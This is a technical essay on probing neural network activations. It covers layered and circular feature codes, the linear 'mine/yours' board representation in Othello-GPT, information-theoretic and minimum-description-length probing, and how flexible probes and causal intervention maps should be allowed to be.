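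The four hidden vectors in the table lie on one line. In order of the first unit's activation, they are B B at 0, B A at 0.4, A B at 1 and A A at 1.4. A threshold at 0.7 separates the lists by their first symbol. The second symbol alternates along the line (B, A, B, A), so no linear probe can classify more than three of the four lists correctly. The hidden vector is still a sum of symbol vectors, so both symbols are linearly represented, but only the first is linearly accessible.

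Changing the second symbol from B to A adds (0.4, −0.4), and changing the first adds (1, −1). These vectors point the same way, so we can't swap the second symbol between two lists along any direction without affecting the first.

### What happens in larger networks

Csordás and colleagues looked for a linear code using a variant of distributed alignment search that assigned each direction to at most one position in the list. If the third position has its own directions, replacing the values along them with those from another list should change only the third symbol. They also looked for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols, which would let a network use the symbol it has just output to find the next one.

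For the layered code, they learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a size factor $s_j$ for each position $j$, with a separate value for every hidden unit. To replace a symbol at position $j$, they changed the hidden vector to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors unit by unit. The table gives the share of edits after which the network output exactly the intended list, averaged over five training runs.

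| Hidden units | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Layered edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first edit changed about half of the positions at once and the other two each changed only one position. But the trend within each of the first two columns is clear. Networks with many units give each position its own directions, medium-sized networks store pairs, and neither linear edit works in the smallest networks.

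The networks' gates also support this account. Each unit in a GRU has a gate that controls how much of the new input enters that unit's part of the hidden vector. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so each position kept its own units. In one with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, which made each symbol's contribution smaller than the last. When the researchers stopped the layered edit from learning how size changes with position, its accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

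The layered edit also works on networks with 1,024 units, even though they have a linear code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because the gates of large networks also close in order, which an edit with a separate size factor for each unit can imitate. So a successful edit doesn't show that the network has only the code the edit is based on.

It is tempting to conclude that networks use linear codes whenever they have room. A separate direction for every combination of symbol and position would take about 300 directions by the researchers' count, far more than 64 units can keep perpendicular. But they also trained networks that received no feedback while repeating the list. With 64 units, these still solved the task, and probes gave very different results on them:

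| Probe on the final hidden vector, 64 units | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Ordinary nonlinear probe | 4% | 95% |
| Probe that peels off one symbol at a time | 97% | 96% |

Sixty-four units are therefore enough for a mostly linear code. Spare capacity makes such a code more likely, but the small networks' use of layers also depends on the feedback, because they couldn't peel the layers off without it.

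The ordinary nonlinear probe fails almost as badly as the linear one on the networks with feedback. Someone who tried only these two probes would conclude that the network didn't encode the list, although it could repeat the list almost perfectly. The scores exaggerate the failure somewhat. Guessing a single symbol would be right about 3% of the time, so a list appears to count as correct only if every symbol is right. A linear probe could therefore read the first symbol well and still score 1%.

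This remains a good counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all or nearly all of a network's features are directions. How far it generalises is unknown. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on one simple task, and a layered code suits lists that the network reads back in a fixed order. They suspect transformers could learn a similar code but did not test this.

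### Circles

A concept can also need more than one direction, as with the circles in networks trained on modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for similar structures in ordinary language models. They first had to define when a feature really has several dimensions, because any two unrelated features can be plotted together in a plane.

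By their definition, a multi-dimensional feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction and a text mentions one breed.

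A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. If the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0, and if the cosine is 0, the sine must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this constraint, since a rotated circle is the same circle.

Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. A low mixture index means that the feature rarely collapses to fewer dimensions.

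To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, and grouped the directions that point in similar ways. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, three formed circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combination of the two indices. For weekdays, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475. The mixture index would be only about 0.29 if the seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, because a narrow band could then catch only two of them, so the real feature is less tidy than the ideal one. The circle appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked intensity and changed the circle's radius, so the whole structure is closer to a cone.

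A linear probe can still read a lot from a circle. The circle's two coordinates, $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$ for day number $k$, are each a weighted sum of the activations. Any single day is also linearly separable from the rest. Along the direction pointing to Monday, for example, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, and the other days are lower. A line cuts a circle into two arcs, so within this plane a linear probe can pick out any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". It also can't recover the day number, because Sunday and Monday are adjacent on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering.

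An earlier version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After other researchers objected, Engels and colleagues clarified that the circles are linear in that they lie in a flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The circles are therefore evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with a version of the hypothesis that allows planes.

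To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about as many as by guessing. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. They then moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. Because everything else was averaged, the experiment tests only whether the plane is sufficient, and the models may also encode the day outside it.

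Another experiment moved the activations to many positions inside and outside the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, the day the model gave as its answer depended on the position's angle. Mistral also placed "very early on Tuesday" slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, so the positions between the days have a sensible meaning.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this type and don't know why. Their method may have missed some, particularly those with more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

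### Straight edits to a curved family

If activations lie along a curve, a straight-line edit between two points on it passes through points that no real input produces. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. This does little harm if later layers read only the angle. If they also used the radius, for example as a measure of certainty, the edit would change that measure too.

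Sarfati and colleagues showed this side effect in 2026 in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They gave it hundreds of integers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and its predictions for the next number had about the right mean and spread. When they varied the mean and kept the spread fixed, the average activation vectors for the different means formed a curve. Varying the spread gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

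Moving the activations in a straight line from their average for one mean to their average for another shifted the model's predictions but also spread them out more. Moving the activations along the curve through the averages in between shifted the mean and hardly changed the spread. An independent reproduction confirmed both results but couldn't match some of the original figures on how the probes' directions change along the curve.

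Linear probes could tell the different means apart at every layer, so an ordinary linear test would have shown nothing unusual. But a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked only for values near them, because the direction that separates neighbours changes along the curve. Adding the curves for the mean and the spread predicted the activations well near the point where the curves cross, but less well when both the mean and the spread were far from that point. These results come from an artificial task with two continuous quantities, so it is not yet clear how common such curves are for more abstract concepts.

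### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The network received only the names of the squares where players had put discs, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

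Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe at any layer had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe reached 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

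They also had evidence that the network uses this representation. When they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output changed to a different disc on one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Their conclusion about the form of the code was still wrong, even though their work included untrained baselines and a successful intervention, which are the checks we would ask for.

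Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's, instead of "black" and "white". The table shows the lowest error at any layer in each paper.

| Probe | Labels | 2022 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
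| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The two papers disagree somewhat about the first probe, but changing the labels has a much larger effect. A linear probe with the new labels makes fewer errors than a nonlinear probe with the old ones.

### Colour as an XOR

For a square with a disc on it, let $c$ be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let $t$ be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's, and let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

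$$m = c\,t, \qquad c = m\,t$$

The second equation follows from the first because $t^2 = 1$. As with food and country, the product is an XOR, so colour is the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it is, up to the choice of which answer we call positive.

| Turn | Disc | $t$ | $c$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
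| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If a layer stores $m$ along one direction, black discs are at +1 on Black's turns and at −1 on White's. If the players move equally often and the discs are balanced, black and white discs both average 0, so a linear probe for colour can't use this direction. Storing $t$ along a second direction doesn't help, because the four combinations of $m$ and $t$ then form the same square as the XOR network's inputs.

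A nonlinear probe can read $m$ and $t$ and multiply them. Nanda suspects, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the original probe did this. If so, the probe itself computed the colour from two concepts that the layer stores linearly.

The new labels suit the task better because the legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. Swapping all the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda came to the labels differently, by noticing that some of the network's units were active on every other move. On odd moves, one of them responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves it responded when those colours were reversed.

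He then trained a linear probe for colour on only one player's moves. It was almost perfectly accurate, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's moves after he reversed its answers. The equation $c = mt$ predicts this, because $t$ is constant within each player's moves, so colour is either the same as "mine" or its opposite.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this interpretation by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations and comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The table gives the average number of wrong and missing moves per position.

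| Edit | Changing a disc's owner | Emptying a square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The original intervention worked because the nonlinear probe depended on the same underlying information. The intervention's success was good evidence that the network uses the board, but it couldn't show whether the code was linear.

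### Where the Othello claims stand now

A linear probe for black and white gets about 75% of the squares right, but this is no evidence that the layer represents the effect of flips in terms of colour. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated the accuracy possible without tracking flips. Recording who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour gives 80%, while the linear probe for black and white scored 74% in this experiment. For "mine" and "yours", ignoring the flips gives 81%, and the linear probe reached 99%.

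Other studies also found that the code is linear in the relative labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that the linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last, and that the probe succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear code for which discs the latest move had flipped. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves.

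That account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares may be legal moves that late in the game, so a simpler rule could be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions as expected in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use both the board representation and a simpler rule.

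The result also depends on the training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes experiments by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. It accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that the board can be decoded almost perfectly from a model that is probably memorising patterns of moves. The championship network is a doubtful example, because on Li and colleagues' own championship version the best nonlinear probe still had 9.4% error, and 5.17% of the network's top predictions were illegal.

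Later work has supported the claim that the network trained on random games represents the board and uses that representation, but has contradicted the claim that the representation is nonlinear.

### Telling the cases apart

Suppose a linear probe fails on a concept, but we know the layer contains the information because the network's output depends on it. The easiest thing to try is a different label. We code the concept and some other property as +1 and −1, multiply them, and train a linear probe on the product. Good choices for the other property are ones that the layer already stores linearly and ones that matter to the task, such as whose turn it is in a game.

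A high score for the product doesn't show that the network uses it, because language models often linearly encode XORs that seem to serve no purpose. The Othello result is convincing because moving the activations along the "mine" direction also changes the predicted moves correctly. For the country concept, similar edits suggested that the network encodes distance from a centre rather than a product with food.

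If no new label works, we can run a cross-condition test. The way the probe fails is informative:

- **The ranking reverses.** The AUC in the second group is close to 0, as it would be for colour in Othello if we trained on Black's turns and tested on White's. The concept is stored as a product with the property that defines the groups.
- **The ranking stays the same but the threshold is wrong.** In the example with A and B, a probe for the second symbol trained on lists that start with A puts its threshold at 1.2. The lists that start with B are at 0 and 0.4, so the probe labels them all B. Its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1. This pattern suggests that the two concepts share a direction at different sizes.
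- **The probe fails even within each group.** Then the property we used to form the groups isn't what hides the concept, and we need either a different property or a curved boundary.

Increasing the degree of a curved probe gradually makes sense, because the first degree that works is a clue to the shape. A boundary of degree $n$ crosses a circle at most $2n$ times, so a quadratic probe can pick out two separate arcs, such as "Monday or Thursday", while "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" needs a cubic one. For a cyclic concept, it is simpler to predict the cosine and sine with two linear probes and calculate the angle from them.

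Low-degree probes are of little use for a long layered code. If each symbol has two possible values, the second symbol changes three times along the line, so reading it takes a polynomial of degree 3. The third takes degree 7 and the ninth degree 511. If probes of degree 2 and 3 both fail on a network that reads or writes a sequence, we should try a probe that outputs one symbol, subtracts its contribution and repeats.

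None of these probes will reveal a curve when linear probes already work, as they do for the mean of a list of numbers. To detect such a curve for a concept with ordered values, we can take the average activation vectors for two values and compare their midpoint with the average for the value halfway between them. If the gap is large compared with the variation between inputs that share a value, the averages lie on a curve, and edits should follow it instead of a straight line.

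## How flexible a probe may be

A more flexible probe misses fewer of the concepts a layer encodes, but it is also better able to compute a concept by itself. In the BlueDot puzzle, a linear probe missed the country concept, although the network used that concept. A nonlinear probe recovered disc colours from Othello-GPT, but probably by multiplying two concepts that the layer stored separately. A nonlinear probe can even compute XOR from the raw inputs, before any unit has computed anything.

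### Why presence is not a finding

The entropy $H(C)$ of a concept is our average uncertainty about its label, measured in bits. It is 1 bit if half of the inputs have the concept. $H(C\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation vector $h$. The difference is the mutual information, which is how much the layer tells us about the concept:

$$I(C;h)=H(C)-H(C\mid h)$$

A hidden layer's activations are a fixed function of the input $x$, so knowing $x$ means knowing $h$ as well. Knowing both can't leave more uncertainty on average than knowing $h$ alone, so $H(C\mid x)\le H(C\mid h)$, and therefore

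$$I(C;h)\le I(C;x)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for every layer of every network without random components. Here it is for the XOR network, with its four inputs equally likely:

| Concept | Bits in the input | Bits in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs are 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The first input is 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hidden layer is there to make XOR linearly separable, and it does, but measuring information in bits doesn't reveal this. The measurement shows only that the layer lost half a bit of information about the first input by mapping (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point.

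If no two inputs share an activation vector, the layer loses no information and the two sides are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this is normally true of language models such as BERT. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same one. We could then in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights.

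The presence of information in a layer isn't enough to show that the layer has learned something. We also need to show what form the information takes or how the network uses it, and the choice of probe determines which forms count. The absence of information can itself be a finding about the layer, because a small ReLU layer sometimes maps different inputs to the same activations.

### Linear probes only

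The usual argument for a linear probe is that it measures what the next layer can extract with a single weighted sum, and that it has little capacity to solve the task by itself. However, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still memorised 71% of random tags.

But the next layer also applies a nonlinearity after the weighted sum. In the puzzle network, a few ReLU units turned distance from a centre back into a linear code, so the network could easily use something that a linear probe couldn't detect. To measure what the rest of the network could extract, the natural choice is a probe with the same shape as the remaining layers. But if the network outputs the concept, such a probe can copy those layers' weights, so we know it can succeed before we look at the layer.

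Some researchers choose linear probes after also trying nonlinear ones. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, probed language models that had read about a series of left and right turns. Linear probes and small nonlinear networks led to the same conclusions, so the researchers kept the linear probes. It was this comparison that gave them a good reason to use linear probes on those layers.

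### The most accurate probe available

Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite position. If probing means estimating $I(C;h)$, we should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. Let $H_q(C\mid h)$ be the probe's average logistic loss on new examples, in bits. This loss equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a gap that is never negative, so

$$I(C;h)\ge H(C)-H_q(C\mid h)$$

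Every probe gives a lower bound on the information a layer holds about a concept, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On the food axis, for example, country texts are at −1 and +1 and the others are at −3 and +3. If the four positions are equally common, the best linear probe has a loss of 1 bit, so it shows only that the layer holds at least 0 bits about country. A quadratic probe's loss can be close to zero, which shows that the layer holds nearly the whole bit. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry about whether the probe has "just learned the task" rests on a false dichotomy, because we find out what information the activations contain by training a probe to predict the labels from them.

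The objection follows from the data-processing inequality. If the layer has kept the whole input, a perfect probe gets the same score on the layer as on the input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about how the network represents it.

Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They did the same with fastText vectors, which represent a word identically in every sentence. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained given BERT's vector and 0.39 given fastText's. But BERT's vectors left less uncertainty than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages. In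 Turkish, BERT's left 0.36 bits and fastText's left 0.23.

This should be impossible under their assumptions, since BERT's vector determines the word, which determines the fastText vector. They attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. Even their estimates of information therefore depended on how easily a probe could extract it. They recommend that future work properly define ease of extraction, but don't attempt to do so themselves.

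The most accurate probe is still the right choice when we want to claim that a layer has lost a concept, because a weak probe's failure is no evidence of that loss.

### Charging for the probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of the effort needed to extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had the trained probe, sending a label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the correct label. That is 0.15 bits at $p=0.9$ and 3.3 bits at $p=0.1$. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

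Their online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on a probe architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels with no probe at all. They both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They then retrain on both blocks, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

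$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that needs many examples pays for it in the early blocks. Suppose we have 800 examples of a yes/no concept, and probes on two layers end up equally accurate after training on all of them:

| Examples | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
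|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.5 | 200 |
| All | | 210 | | 550 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. A probe on either layer lets us send them in fewer bits, but the concept is much easier to learn from layer A.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

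| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. For types of grammatical phrase, probes on the first layer were 86.4% accurate with trained weights and 77.6% accurate with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits respectively.

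A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that add more length than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar total lengths, which is reassuring because they measure effort in different ways.

Description length avoids the problem with mutual information because it can fall from one layer to the next as a concept becomes easier to learn, even though no information is added. But it also depends on the type of probe. A quadratic probe might learn the country concept from a few dozen examples, while a ReLU network has to approximate the curve with many straight pieces and so may need more. Voita and Titov found that their results held across ten probe settings, but all ten were ReLU networks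 with one or two hidden layers, so this doesn't show how much another type of probe would change the lengths. Neither probe's description length necessarily reflects how hard the concept is for the network's next layer to use, because that layer had a whole training run to learn its weights.

### Probe families from symmetry

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right family of probes from a principle about networks that give identical outputs for every input. A concept shouldn't count as readable in one such network and unreadable in another merely because their hidden layers use different coordinates.

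Suppose two networks give the same outputs, and their last hidden layers $h$ and $h'$ have equal size and output weights $W$ and $W'$. Then $Wh=W'h'$. If $W'$ maps no nonzero direction to zero, some matrix $M$ undoes $W'$, and $h'=MWh$. The second hidden layer is therefore a linear function of the first, plus a constant shift if the output units have biases. Lee and Kondor also assume that the activation vectors span the whole space and that $W$ maps no nonzero direction to zero, which makes the map invertible. So if a family of probes contains a probe, it should also contain the versions we get by stretching, rotating or shifting the coordinates.

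The second requirement, which keeps the probes shallow, is that every probe must be a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. The only families of continuous functions that satisfy both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. In one dimension, for example, shifting $z^2$ gives $(z+t)^2=z^2+2tz+t^2$, which is still a weighted sum of $z^2$, $z$ and a constant. Shifting a ReLU gives $\max(0,z+t)$, which bends at a different place for every $t$, so no finite list covers all the shifted versions. Ordered by degree, linear probes are the first of these polynomial families and quadratic probes are the second.

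A full quadratic probe has many coefficients, though, so Lee and Kondor also use a low-rank version that adds a linear probe to the product of two others. They tested it on subject–verb agreement, where the label depends on whether the subject and verb match in number. The input for each word pair was 60 scores from linear probes on the Pythia language models. On the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the AUC was 0.755 for a linear probe, 0.872 for the full quadratic probe and 0.955 for the low-rank one. The full probe has 1,891 coefficients and fitted its training data almost perfectly, while the low-rank one has fewer than 200. A quadratic probe may therefore fail just because it has too many coefficients for the data.

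I don't think the theorem is much reason to avoid small neural networks as probes. A network with ten hidden units passes the coordinate test because its first layer can compensate for any stretching, rotation or shift. It fails only the second requirement, because the sum of two such networks can need 20 hidden units. The low-rank probes also fail it, because the sum of two products isn't generally a single product.

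The symmetry is also exact only at the last hidden layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge. In an earlier ReLU layer, we can reorder the units, or double one unit's output and halve its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. We generally can't rotate the axes, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. A probe restricted to a few units depends on the choice of axes and so fails Lee and Kondor's test, but it is reasonable here.

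### Causal tests have the same problem

It would be convenient if interventions settled the matter, since they test what the network uses. But a search for an intervention also has a family of allowed maps. Distributed alignment search swaps coordinates of a rotated activation vector. To find a variable with a nonlinear code, we could replace the rotation with any invertible function $\phi$:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

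Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on $\phi$, this test says almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activation vector.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
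- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Suppose the algorithm has a variable $v$ that the network never computes. Since the activation vector identifies the input, $\phi$ can compute $v$ itself and put it in the first coordinate, with the rest of the information in the others. Swapping the first coordinate often gives a combination that no input produces. $\phi^{-1}$ can map that combination to any activation vector, including one for which the network outputs exactly what the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, even though $v$ is computed by $\phi$ and not by the network.

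The theorem doesn't cover every small network. It excludes our XOR network, for example, because the hidden layer gives two inputs the same activation vector. The proof also shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. Their task was to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and they used reversible neural networks as $\phi$. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially at the third layer of a small network, which seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. With the nonlinear maps, however, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on the first layer of an untrained copy.

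The results for language models are more extreme. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Ann, Tom and the book, and the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map's accuracy was nearly perfect from the start. Rotations did well only late in training, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

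For one algorithm, in which the hypothesised variable was a complete copy of the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the layer does seem to contain the object. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore applies to unlimited maps, but not necessarily to the more limited ones people can train today.

Their most useful result for practice comes from a further experiment in which the training and test sentences shared no names. The learned map failed on these test sentences, although it had generalised to new sentences under the ordinary split. The problem therefore shows up on a held-out set with new names but not on a standard one.

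Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a probe may be. They suggest linear maps where we have reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise a compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They find it intuitive that rotations are more trustworthy because their accuracy follows the model's, but say they can't justify this formally. Related work doesn't settle the question either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats it as a matter of which operations on a network may count as evidence for an algorithm. It also notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable in a nonlinear form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a valid match between a network and an algorithm, and examines which changes of coordinates preserve it.

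Restricting ourselves to linear maps doesn't fully prevent misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example in which changing the gender of a sentence's subject should not affect whether the verb is plural, but even a rotation or a linear map can make it appear to, by using an added neuron that plays no causal role in the model. The misleading swap in Makelov and colleagues' copying network similarly worked through a dormant unit.

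### Raising the complexity one step at a time

Since no family of probes is right for every layer, we can use several and look at where the score rises. For a small network, I would do it like this:

1. Fit a linear probe, a quadratic probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer, using the same examples and splits. Tune the penalty separately for each. If there are too many units for a full quadratic probe, reduce them with PCA first or use a low-rank version.
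2. Fit the same three probes to the raw input and to the same layer of several untrained networks.
3. For each probe, calculate its gain over the next simpler one, and compare this with the gain on the two baselines.
4. Starting with the simplest probe that scores well, make the edit that its form suggests and check that the output changes as predicted.
5. Move to a more complex form only if the simpler edit fails or leaves much of the effect unexplained.

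Suppose the AUCs on held-out examples are these:

| Probe | Raw input | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Small neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Switching from a linear to a quadratic probe raises the score by 0.37 on the trained layer, but by only 0.05 on the raw input and 0.08 on the untrained layer. Training has therefore put the concept into a form that a quadratic boundary can separate. We would have missed this with only the neural network probe, which scores 0.98 on the trained layer, hardly better than its 0.95 on the raw input. With only the linear probe, we would have concluded that the layer has almost no trace of the concept.

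If two steps give nearly equal scores, the online code can help us choose between them. We already train each probe on increasing amounts of data to see whether the baselines catch up, so computing the code length takes little extra work. We should compare lengths only for the same examples in the same blocks, because the total grows with the number of labels.

A layer can change how a concept is encoded even if probes read the concept no better from that layer than from the raw input. In the puzzle network, a linear probe could already read country from the second layer, so no probe could do much better at the third. The encoding changed from linear to quadratic at the third layer, which we can see by comparing the same three probes across neighbouring layers.

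The edit in step 4 should have as little freedom as possible. For a linear code, we move the point along one direction. For a distance code, we move it towards or away from the centre, as in the plane analysis. An unrestricted $\phi$ is so powerful because it can produce a new activation vector for each combination of inputs, which neither of these edits can do. If we have to train a nonlinear map, we should test it on names or objects left out of its training data, and train an equally large map on an untrained network for comparison. An interchange accuracy of 95% is weak evidence that the trained network encodes the concept if the untrained network gives 90%.

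Starting with the simplest probe matters because edits based on a more complex one can also succeed, as they did in Othello-GPT. The linear description of its board is preferable because it explains the same behaviour more simply, though that doesn't prove it correct. A network may also use two codes at once, in which case an edit based on the simpler one should leave part of the output unexplained.

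The three steps don't cover every code either. To read the lists in Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks, a probe had to decode and remove one symbol at a time. That probe is a simple program, though it isn't simple by the standards of polynomials. If all three probes fail on a concept that the network's output clearly depends on, it is probably more useful to work out what the next layer does with the activations and build a probe that does the same than to add more hidden units to the probe.
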